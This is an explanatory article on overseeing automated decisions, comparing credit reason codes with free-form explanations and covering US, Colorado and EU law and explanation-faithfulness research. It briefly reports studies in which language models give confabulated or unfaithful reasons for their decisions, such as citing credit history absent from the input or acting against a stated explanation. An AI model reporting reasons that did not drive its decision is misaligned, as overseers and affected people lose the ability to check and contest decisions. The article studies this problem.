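# Fixed reason codes versus free-form explanations for overseeing AI decisions

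## What are fixed reason codes and free-form explanations, and what must an overseer get from them?

Organisations that use computers to make decisions about people, such as lenders and benefit agencies, often have to give a reason for each decision. One common form is a *reason code*, an entry from a fixed list of permitted reasons, such as "Length of employment". Another is a *free-form explanation*, which gives the reasons in ordinary language. US lenders have sent out codes for decades. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write fluent prose cheaply enough for an organisation to attach a paragraph to every decision. The auditors, regulators and managers who oversee these decisions can therefore choose between the two forms. The choice matters if one form describes the decision more accurately or is easier to check.

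Suppose a lender refuses a man a car loan. It sends him an adverse action notice, the letter US law requires in such a case, with three reasons ticked: "Length of employment", "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". All three are on a sample form in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The form lists 23 named reasons and ends with "Other, specify". The lender could instead have written him a paragraph. It might say that he started his present job only in March, that a large part of his pay already goes to other debts, and that he has applied for credit five times since the summer. It might add that all this suggests his finances are under strain and that a new loan would make things worse.

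An auditor with the three codes can open the file, look up when the job began, compare the debts with the income and count the inquiries. She can also count how many other applicants got the same three codes that month. She can't learn from the codes how long he would have needed to hold the job. The free-form paragraph gives more detail, and she can check the month and the five applications just as easily. "Under strain" is harder to check because no field in the file records it, and if the next applicant's letter mentions "stretched finances", she has to decide whether that is the same reason. Neither version shows whether the lender refused him for these reasons or for another, such as the age of the car.

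### Codes, prose and the forms between them

The *code list*, also called a closed vocabulary of justification, is the whole set of permitted entries. A list has a *coverage gap* when no entry states the true reason for a decision. For example, some lenders consider only references from banks and disregard those from finance companies. If the closest entry on such a lender's form is "insufficient credit references", the form lacks the true reason. The CFPB does not let the lender tick that entry instead. The lender must add the missing reason to the form, or tick "Other" and write the reason in. "Other" is a *catch-all code*, an entry that can stand for any unlisted reason. A lender who writes a reason next to it has in effect added a short free-form explanation to a form made up of codes.

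Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, sorted explanations in a similar way after reviewing 65 datasets of them, most written by people. They found three kinds. A *highlight* marks the words in the input that account for the answer. A *free-text* explanation can add information from outside the input. For example, when the question is whether a white race dog running on a track is the same as a white race dog running around his yard, the explanation might be, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A *structured* explanation is also in natural language but has to follow some constraint, such as a required set of inference rules or a chain of separate facts. Reason codes resemble highlights because most of them point to an item in the application, and they resemble structured explanations because the writer has to stay within limits set beforehand. *Faithfulness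 of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) notes that the restricted form of highlights makes them easier to measure but less useful for understanding how a model decides.

### Faithful, plausible and good reasons

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued for separating the two because many researchers conflated them. The lender's reason, "Length of employment", is faithful if the system marked the man down mainly for his short employment. If the system refused him because of the age of the car, the same reason is unfaithful but just as plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can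 be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest this may be the worst case, since the judge relies on the account and it has legal consequences.

A *confabulation* is a sincere-sounding reason that played no part in the decision. Suppose a loan officer rejects an applicant on a hunch, without noticing the employment date. When asked later, he is sure that the applicant's short employment was the reason. He is not lying, and the date in the file is correct, so checking the file will not reveal the error.

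Even a single reason code can be read in two ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that when an explanation names a factor, it can mean that the decision depended on that factor, or that the factor was enough to support the decision. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy and everyone without an income, and an applicant has both problems. The code "bankruptcy" passes a test of sufficiency, because the bankruptcy was enough for the refusal. It fails a test of dependence, because the lender would have refused the applicant anyway for having no income. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to choose a reading and justify it by how the explanation will be used. Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation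 simplifies the model and so will misrepresent it somewhere.

An explanation can be faithful even if the reason it reports is a bad one. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rule, requires a lender to disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender that refused people for their religion and said so in the notice would be faithfully reporting an illegal ground, and a regulator could act on it. Shanklin and colleagues describe the reverse, a lender that bases its decision on a protected characteristic but discloses something innocuous, which hides the violation from the regulator. An overseer who marks explanations down for giving bad reasons will therefore reward lenders that hide their real ones.

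### Form and source

Codes and prose are forms of explanation, and either form can express a reason from either of two sources. A *computed reason* is one that somebody derives from the decision rule or the model itself by a stated procedure. A *self-reported reason* is one that the decision-maker, human or model, gives when asked.

| | Reason code | Free-form explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Computed** | A credit scorecard's weakest items, printed as codes | A rule engine's record of its steps, put into sentences |
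| **Self-reported** | A loan officer or a language model picks codes from a list | A language model explains its own decision in a paragraph |

A scorecard gives points for each item in an application, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is too low. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with the average for people who just passed, and print the largest shortfalls as codes. The CFPB accepts this as one method among several. Lenders whose staff decide by judgment can use the same checklist of codes. Their reasons must relate to the factors the person actually reviewed. With no points to compare, someone has to remember and report those factors, so some codes were self-reported long before language models existed.

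In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four small language models act as loan officers. Each model read a mortgage application and a list of nine standard denial codes, then gave its decision on one line and its codes on another. A model tuned for finance often picked "credit history" even though the prompt contained no credit information, so a fixed list does not rule out confabulation.

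A free-form explanation can be written from computed results. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria and the patient's record into logical conditions. A solver, a program that works out whether such conditions can all hold together, decides whether the patient is eligible and keeps a trace of the derivation. Another solver finds the smallest change that would reverse the outcome. A language model then turns the results into sentences for the clinician. The model may mistranslate the criteria or the record, and it may also misdescribe the results. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model that narrates a faithful computed explanation may read too much into it, leave things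 out or invent causes.

When a model explains its own decision in prose, nothing outside the model fixes the content. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such self-explanations are faithful, partly because the model generates them by the same process as the decision, with no access to information about that process. Some models explain after they answer, while others first write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. A chain of thought can shape the answer that follows, unlike a later justification, but it is still the model's own report. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations do help others predict what a model will do, though it also describes a model acting against its stated explanation after the researchers swapped the genders of the people in a dilemma.

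Credit codes and chain of thought are in opposite corners of the table because credit codes are calculated and come from a fixed list, while chain of thought is neither. If a comparison finds the codes truer, it can't show whether the list or the calculation is the reason. The decision-maker usually differs too, since credit codes usually explain a short sum that a clerk could redo, and chain of thought comes from a network with billions of parameters. A fair comparison changes one thing at a time, for example by having the same model give its reasons once in codes and once in prose, or by presenting the same computed finding in two wordings.

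Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations of three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They used an attribution method, which alters parts of the input and measures the effect on the answer, to find the text that mattered most. They put this evidence into words either with a fixed template or with a language model that rewrote it more fluently. Then they asked another language model to predict the first model's answer to a new question on the same passage, with and without the explanation. Templates that quoted the top sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while the fluent rewriting raised it by about 2. The rewriting added nothing to the computed evidence and seems to have lost some of it. The experiment measures help in prediction, which is not quite the same as faithfulness,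 and the reader was a language model rather than a person. The results also don't support dismissing all self-reports, because chains of thought helped the predictor more than any of the computed explanations did.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer wants a stated reason to be true to the decision, complete, comparable across cases, checkable against the record, and useful to the person affected. A format can do well on some of these and badly on others.

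An explanation is faithful if it is true to the decision, and an overseer cannot establish this by reading the explanation carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, but every highlight would be false as an account of the model. To check faithfulness, an overseer has to see how somebody derived the reason, or change the input and see how the decision responds.

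A complete explanation includes every main ground for the decision. US lenders must disclose every principal reason for a refusal, although the CFPB thinks that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A complete explanation must also leave out factors that did not matter. One common test of faithfulness is to insert a word into a model's input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. As Siegel and colleagues observe, a model could pass every time by repeating its whole input, but nobody would learn which words had mattered.

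Comparability lets an overseer look for patterns that no single file reveals. Codes make this easier because the same ground gets the same label, and anyone can count labels. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of US mortgage records from 2018 to 2021 in which lenders gave "Other" as the reason more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants. If each lender had written a paragraph instead, someone would have had to sort the paragraphs into categories first. But the labels are coarse. Two applicants with the same code may have fallen short by very different amounts, and a model can weigh their cases differently.

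A reason is checkable only if it points to something in the record that could turn out to be wrong, which a bare "Other" does not. EU law now gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to an account of how their data led to the result, full enough to check and contest it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Both the facts and the rule need checking. Researchers for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested whether people could spot errors of each type in credit decisions. They reported in the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* that the method of explanation significantly affected whether people could do so, and that the effect varied with the type of error. An applicant given the reason "Length of employment" knows where to look for a wrong date but has little basis for disputing the rule, since US lenders need not explain how or why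 a factor counted against him.

How useful a reason is to the person affected depends largely on *recourse*, meaning what that person can change to get a different decision. A reason can be true and checkable without offering recourse. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives a test case based on US public housing rules, in which a family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it from public housing. A language model correctly gave the assets as a reason for the refusal and cited the right regulation, but it did not give the home as a reason. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

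## How do lenders turn a credit decision into a few stated reasons?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbade lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status but did not make them explain a refusal. Amendments in 1976 extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to the reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the main argument for this right in the legislative history was that lenders who know they must explain a decision are less likely to discriminate. A lender who refused someone on an illegal ground would have to either admit it or give a false reason in writing.

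Legislators also wanted applicants to learn from the stated reasons. An applicant who is told that her debts are too high can pay some off before she applies again, but she can do little if she is told only that she falls below the lender's standards. The notice can also expose errors. If the lender relied on a late payment that belongs to someone else with the same name, she can use the stated reason to find the entry to dispute.

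These purposes can call for different reasons. To deter discrimination, a notice has to give the true reason for the decision, even if the applicant can do nothing about it. To teach her, it has to show where she fell short of approval. To help her find mistakes, it may have to include items she would never think of trying to improve, since any item that hurt her application could be wrong.

Lenders follow Regulation B, which implements the Act. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it sends either the reasons or a notice of the right to request them, so some applicants see the reasons only if they ask. The regulation rules out two vague answers that a lender could give to almost everyone it refuses: that the applicant did not meet its internal standards, and that her score was too low.

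### What counts as a reason

The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation explains the requirement in nine numbered comments. The comments set strict standards for accuracy but give lenders a good deal of choice in how they find the reasons.

Lenders must disclose every principal reason, but the CFPB gives no threshold for "principal", and it advises against listing more than four reasons without forbidding it. If one item lowered an applicant's score by 60 points and four others lowered it by two points each, the lender can reasonably list only the first. If five items each lowered the score by about 12 points, the lender must either list all five, against the advice, or decide that one of them was not principal.

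The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender whose scorecard has no item for length of residence cannot give that as a reason. "Incomplete application" is an acceptable reason only if the lender lacked the information to decide. If it had enough information and refused credit, it must give the actual grounds.

The CFPB is much less demanding about detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". An applicant can guess that this means her residence was too short, but she can't tell from "number of credit accounts" whether the lender marked her down for having too many accounts or too few.

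### Two approved methods, one scorecard

A lender using a scorecard has to decide which items lowered the applicant's score the most, and it can only do so by comparing the applicant with someone else. The applicant or average it uses for comparison is called the *reference profile*. The CFPB describes two: the average score on each item among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average among all applicants. With either one, the lender reports the items on which the refused applicant fell furthest below the average.

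Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who scores 145 on a scorecard with five items and a pass mark of 205. One item is utilization, the share of her credit limits that she is using. Another is inquiries, the number of times lenders have recently looked at her credit report.

| Item | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
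| Payment history | 30 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Utilization | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Inquiries | 30 | 35 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| Income | 40 | 30 | −10 | 35 | −5 |
| Total | 145 | 210 | 65 | 215 | 70 |

When the lender compares her with people who barely pass, her three weakest items, weakest first, are payment history, utilization and length of credit history. When it compares her with all applicants, they are utilization, payment history and inquiries. The lender may send either list, although the scorecard, the application and the decision are the same.

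The two methods produce different notices if the lender gives one reason or three. With two reasons, they produce the same pair, and the CFPB does not prescribe an order. With four, they produce the same set, because income is the only item left and she did better than average on it. Always listing four would avoid the problem in this case, but the lender would then be giving a shortfall of only five points as a principal reason.

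Both lists are accurate. Comparing her with people who just pass explains why the lender refused her when it accepted others, while comparing her with all applicants explains how she differs from the usual applicant, which is a slightly different question. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a notice should use a reference profile tied to the standard for approval, preferably close to the pass mark, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender said no instead of yes. A profile near the pass mark also shows the applicant where she fell short, whereas a very strong profile could suggest improvements she doesn't need in order to qualify.

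The all-applicant average works especially badly for a lender that refuses most people, because its average applicant fails too. In an extreme case, the averages could exactly match this woman's points: 30, 20, 25, 30 and 40. She would then be 60 points below the pass mark with no shortfall on any item, and the method would give the lender no reasons to put in the notice.

Lenders may calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it, so one lender may compare applicants with people who applied years ago and another with people who applied last month. They may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method, but the CFPB does not say how similar the results must be. Suppose a lender measures each item against the maximum points available, and the maximums are 80, 65, 50, 50 and 75. The shortfalls are then 50, 45,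 25, 20 and 35. Payment history and utilization still come first, but income is now third. It would be odd to tell her that income was a main reason for the refusal when she has more income points than the average person who just passes.

An auditor who compares lenders needs to know which method each one uses. If one lender gives "inquiries" as a reason far more often than another, the auditor can't tell from the codes alone whether that lender treats inquiries more harshly or uses the same scorecard with a different reference profile.

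### From many inputs to one reason

Scorecards and models often use several inputs for what an applicant would see as one subject. "Payment history" might combine the number of late payments in the past two years, the time since the last one and the most serious one on record. The lender has to turn these into a reason that the applicant can understand. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that groups related inputs into factors, each matching a reason the bank could give. The procedure then calculates how much each group contributed to the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile. It uses an attribution method suited to machine-learning models, but on an ordinary scorecard the lender can just add up the points.

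The stated reasons can depend on whether the lender groups related inputs before or after ranking them. Suppose the woman's 30 points for payment history consist of 8, 10 and 12 points on three inputs, and people who just pass average 20 on each. Her shortfalls are 12, 10 and 8, a total of 30. If the lender groups the inputs first, payment history is her weakest item. If it ranks them separately, utilization comes first with a shortfall of 25 and length of credit history second with 15, ahead of all three payment inputs. A lender that ranked separately and gave two reasons would therefore leave out payment history, where she fell furthest short. That would be hard to reconcile with the rule against excluding a principal reason.

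Grouping can also hide a factor that lowered the score. Another applicant might lose 20 points for the number of his late payments but gain 15 because the last one was long ago. His shortfall for the group is only five points, so his notice may not mention payment history. That is a fair summary of the group's overall effect, but it is less useful if the lender miscounted his late payments. The error could have lowered his score by up to 20 points, and the notice would give him no reason to look for it.

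The choice of reference profile matters less when the groups are wider. If the lender combines payment history, length of credit history and inquiries into a single reason, "credit history", the woman's shortfall on it is 50 against people who just pass and 45 against all applicants. Utilization comes second both times, with 25 and 30. The two approved methods now give the same reasons in the same order, but only because the notice is less specific. She can't tell whether the problem is her late payments, her short record or the number of inquiries. The requirement to give specific reasons limits how widely a lender can group factors, and the CFPB's sample checklist lists inquiries separately.

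### When a person decides, or a person and a score

When a loan officer makes the decision without a scorecard, which the CFPB calls a judgmental system, the reasons must meet the same standard of accuracy. The standard is harder to enforce because an auditor can't check the reasons by redoing a subtraction, as with a scorecard, and has to rely on notes and the officer's own account.

When a lender uses both a scoring system and an officer's judgment, the reasons have to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. Suppose the lender with the pass mark of 205 sends applications that score between 200 and 210 to an officer for a closer look, and officers can also refuse applicants who score higher.

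- An applicant with 145 points fails on the score alone. The reasons must be items on the scorecard.
- An applicant with 220 points passes, but an officer reads the file and refuses him because of late payments. The reasons must come from the officer's review, even though the scorecard also counted late payments and he passed it.
- An applicant with 203 points is in what the CFPB calls a gray band, where the score does not settle the matter. If the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the review. The advice about four reasons applies to the combined total.

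Some lenders also have rules for automatically denying certain applicants, such as those who have declared bankruptcy, are minors or have a bad record with the same lender. In that case the lender must disclose the specific factor that triggered the rule. The applicant's weakest scorecard items are irrelevant, since a better score would not have changed the decision.

Auditors therefore need a record of which stage produced the refusal before they can check the reason.

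### Key factors explain a score, not a decision

A US refusal letter often contains a second, similar-looking list, required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the law on credit reports. A lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors usually explain a score that another company calculated from the applicant's credit report, and they do not explain how the lender used that score.

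A lender might refuse a man because he has been in his job for only two months, even though his credit score is good enough. If high card balances have lowered that score, its key factors will mention the balances but not his length of employment, which credit scores of this kind do not normally take into account. If he reads only the key factors, he may pay off his cards, apply again and be refused again. Even people with very good scores can receive a list of key factors, since something usually keeps a score below the maximum.

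For this reason the CFPB does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the principal reasons under ECOA. It also isn't enough for the lender to say that it obtained and used a credit report. If the lender refused the applicant because the report showed overdue debts, it has to give those debts as the reason. The CFPB's sample forms have room for both the key factors and the principal reasons, so an auditor counting reasons has to take them from the right part of the letter.

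### The law in December 2026

The rules on reasons stayed in place when the CFPB made large changes to the rest of Regulation B in 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (91 Fed. Reg. 21620), published on April 22, amended the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The amendments did not cover section 1002.9, which contains the duty to give reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notification requirements remain in place. In 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars about notices and complex algorithms, but the statute and the official interpretation stayed the same.

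The rule does affect what a regulator can do with the reasons. It removed the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking policy that fell more heavily on one group. Suppose the codes show that "length of residence" accounts for far more refusals among applicants of one race than of another. Under the amended regulation, that pattern is not a violation in itself, though it could still help to show that the lender treated people differently because of their race, which remains illegal. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change guts the agency's fair lending enforcement. If that is right, the same notices now deter discrimination less, because lenders have less reason to fear that anyone will act on them.

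#### Colorado

Colorado is moving in the other direction. From January 1, 2027, the state's *Senate Bill 26-189* will apply to automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). After an adverse outcome, an organisation using such a system has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to find out which system and what kinds of personal data it used, correct wrong data, and ask for a human review.

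Colorado's Act requires that the reviewer have the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must not simply default to that output. ECOA notices are for applicants, and overseers use them afterwards, but Colorado separately entitles the reviewer to the reasons.

The Act does not mention principal reasons in its list of what the affected person must receive. The state's lawyers supplied them in the first draft of the detailed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), dated August 11. Under the draft, an organisation has to give the principal reasons specifically, and as under Regulation B, a reference to internal standards is not enough. The draft then goes further than the federal rules in two ways:

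- If a reason rests on an inference, the organisation must identify the inference and the data behind it. An employer that turned someone down because of a guess about her socioeconomic status would have to say so, and say that it based the guess on her employment history and where she lives.
- If a reason rests on a score, the organisation must disclose the score and the data behind it. A landlord might have to tell a tenant that he is paying a larger deposit because he scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on his rental history and credit score.

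An organisation that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply, so the complexity of a model is no excuse.

Lenders have to explain less under the draft. A lender that refuses a loan and sends a proper ECOA notice does not have to write a second set of reasons. It only has to add the information about the system and the applicant's rights, and send everything within 30 days. It is a little strange that the landlord must explain the inference and the data while the lender can still give only "length of employment" as a reason. But the exemption depends on the federal notice, so a bank that sends an overdue card account to collections without an ECOA notice must give the fuller Colorado explanation. In the draft's example, the bank tells the customer that it used her location, credit score and payment history to infer how likely she was to repay.

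The department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the new version still went beyond the Act. He also complained that the department's promise that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust does not bind anyone. By December 2 the department had adopted its rules, which expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Other details of the August draft may have changed before adoption.

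#### The European Union

In the EU, a person can ask for more than the names of the factors. The leading case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month, after an automated assessment by the credit information firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor risk. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that rating.

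The Court thought that handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It suggested that the firm might instead tell the customer how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. If the firm regards some of the information as a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

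A US lender can send the woman with 145 points three item names: payment history, utilization and length of credit history. An explanation of the kind the Court suggested could show her that if she matched barely passing applicants on payment history and utilization, her score would rise only to 200, still five points short, and that if she matched them on all three items, it would rise to 215.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this article to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed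 postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the section that defines them. Neither the Court nor the AI Act requires lenders to use codes or prose. A European explanation could include a code, but a lender that sent only the words "payment history" would not have explained how it used the applicant's data.

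## Do computed reason codes match the model that made the decision?

On a scorecard, each item has its own points, so a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Some lenders now use machine-learning models that learn from past loans how risk depends on dozens or hundreds of inputs. In these models, the effect of one input can depend on the value of another, so inputs don't have fixed points to subtract. A lender can still compute reasons from such a model, and the better methods find inputs that moved the score. But the reasons also depend on how the method divides joint effects among inputs and on the reference profile used for comparison, both of which the lender chooses.

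### Splitting a score when factors interact

Credit models of this kind usually predict the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability is above a cutoff. A higher score is therefore worse for the applicant, unlike on a scorecard. The calculations below use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default. A 10% chance of default is −2.2 in log-odds, and a 20% chance is −1.4.

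Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and high utilization, and the lender compares her with an approved reference profile that has neither. In the lender's model, a short history alone adds 0.5 to the log-odds, high utilization alone adds 1.5, and the two together add 4. To divide the 4 between them, the lender can start from the reference profile and switch to her values one at a time. If her history is switched first, it adds 0.5 and utilization adds the other 3.5. If utilization is switched first, it adds 1.5 and her history adds 2.5. Both divisions are true of the model, because two of the four units arise only when the factors occur together and the model doesn't assign those units to either factor.

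Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed taking the average over the orders. The applicant's short history then gets 1.5 and her utilization gets 2.5. This is the method that Wells Fargo's researchers combined with the grouping of related inputs. Its name is *baseline Shapley*, after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the gains of a cooperative game among the players. For a model with K factors, the contribution of factor k is

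φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out k, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. f(S) is the model's log-odds for a profile with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference profile's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k. With three factors, it is 1/3 when k switches first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where k switches second, and 1/3 when k switches last.

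The contributions always add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the reference profile. The lender ranks them and prints the largest as reason codes. If the model has no interactions, every order gives the same contributions, and the method reduces to the subtraction on a scorecard. For K factors, the lender has to score 2^K profiles, which is 1,024 for ten factors and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider twenty manageable and suggest grouping the inputs when there are more.

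They tested the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network with ten inputs and a cutoff at a 25% chance of default. One refused applicant had a 29.4% predicted chance of default. Her credit age (the time since her first credit product) accounted for 59% of the gap between her and the reference profile, and her recent inquiries accounted for 36%, so the notice would give those two reasons.

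The reference profile in this example used the 75th percentile of each input and had a predicted default chance of only 1.6%. The applicant's log-odds of default differed from the profile's by 3.24, but she missed the cutoff by only about 0.22. The reasons therefore mostly explain why she scored worse than an excellent applicant, although she only had to meet the cutoff. The method works equally well with a profile near the cutoff, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend.

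Mixed profiles may also be impossible. Utilization is the card balance divided by the limit, so the applicant's balance may not fit the reference profile's limit and utilization. The model was not trained on such profiles, and its scores for them may be unreliable. Nair and colleagues advise switching strongly correlated inputs together, which also makes the reasons easier to read. Another of their refused applicants had three separate inputs for late payments, which contributed 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap individually and 76% as a group.

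### Testing the tools on real credit files

Many commercial tools use a related method called SHAP, which averages over other people's values for an input instead of using the value from one reference profile. Another common tool, LIME, makes small changes to the applicant's data and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested both kinds of tool with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools against consumer lending rules.

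Seven companies took part in the project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The models predicted defaults among people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs from the credit report. Two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost, used all 652. XGBoost adds up the results of many small decision trees. Four companies also built models of their own.

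Each tool had to name the four inputs that contributed most to each of 3,000 refusals. Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers devised two indirect tests of faithfulness, which they called fidelity.

- In the *neighbour test*, they looked for another applicant who matched the refused one as closely as possible on the four inputs. If the model accepted this neighbour, something other than those four inputs must have mattered.
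- In the *perturbation test*, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured the fall in the predicted chance of default. They compared it with the fall after changing four random inputs, or the four inputs most closely correlated with the ones the tool had named.

The table shows the averages for SHAP tools that picked the four largest contributions towards default, for LIME tools, and for inputs chosen at random.

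| | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: change in default chance | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: change in default chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards default (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools did well on both tests and handled correlated inputs correctly every time. LIME was barely better than chance. A lender that bought the wrong tool could have sent thousands of notices with reasons little better than random picks from the credit file.

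Small differences in how a company used a tool could matter as much as which tool it chose. Two further SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contribution and ignored its direction, so an input that had strongly helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusing her. With the worse of these two tools, the complex models accepted 24% of the neighbours.

Improving the four inputs identified by even the best tool reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals. The reasons could still have been accurate, because some applicants were far above the cutoff and a model with 652 inputs gives little weight to any one input. For example, it may record late mortgage payments separately at 30, 60 and 90 days, so improving only one of these changes little. On the companies' own models, the share of refusals reversed ranged from 11% to 38%.

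#### Do different tools give the same reasons?

Blattner and Spiess also counted how many of the four inputs two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. Pairs of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 inputs on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 on the logistic regression and 0.3 on the complex models. So even tools that passed the fidelity tests had, on average, fewer than half of their inputs in common when the model was complex.

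The researchers think most of this disagreement is between inputs that carry nearly the same information, and the inputs the better tools chose were closely correlated. Sorting the inputs into broader categories raised agreement less than this suggests. With 14 categories, such as utilization and severe delinquency, the better SHAP tools still agreed on only 2.3 reasons out of four. With four categories based on the type of loan, they agreed on 3.1. But the LIME tools, which had chosen almost none of the same inputs, then agreed on 2.4, so much of the agreement must come from having so few categories.

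The same tool also gave different reasons for different models. With the better SHAP tools, no pair of models shared more than 30% of their reasons, the figure for XGBoost and the larger neural network. This is not necessarily a fault, because two models trained on the same data can use different inputs to reach the same refusal, but it means a faithful notice has to describe the model the lender used.

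#### What the study left open

The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not check how lenders translate inputs into reason codes. Even if a tool correctly found that a 90-day delinquency mattered, the lender might still attach the wrong code to it. The researchers also had no known right answers, so they could compare the tools with each other and with chance but could not measure how often a tool found the true main reasons.

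The study is partly out of date, because its credit data end in 2017 and its results describe the tools as the companies ran them at the time. In one of the circulars it withdrew in 2025, the CFPB had told lenders to validate the accuracy of methods that approximate a complex model, but had not explained how. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), developed with a group of banks, describes some common techniques as well accepted but still treats the choice and validation of a tool as important risk questions for each lender. Work published in late 2026 helps explain why the tests are hard to settle and how much the reference profile matters.

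### Measures of faithfulness can disagree

On the logistic regression, the better SHAP tools outperformed LIME on the neighbour test, but LIME outperformed them on the perturbation test. The rankings can differ because the neighbour test measures sufficiency, while the perturbation test measures dependence.

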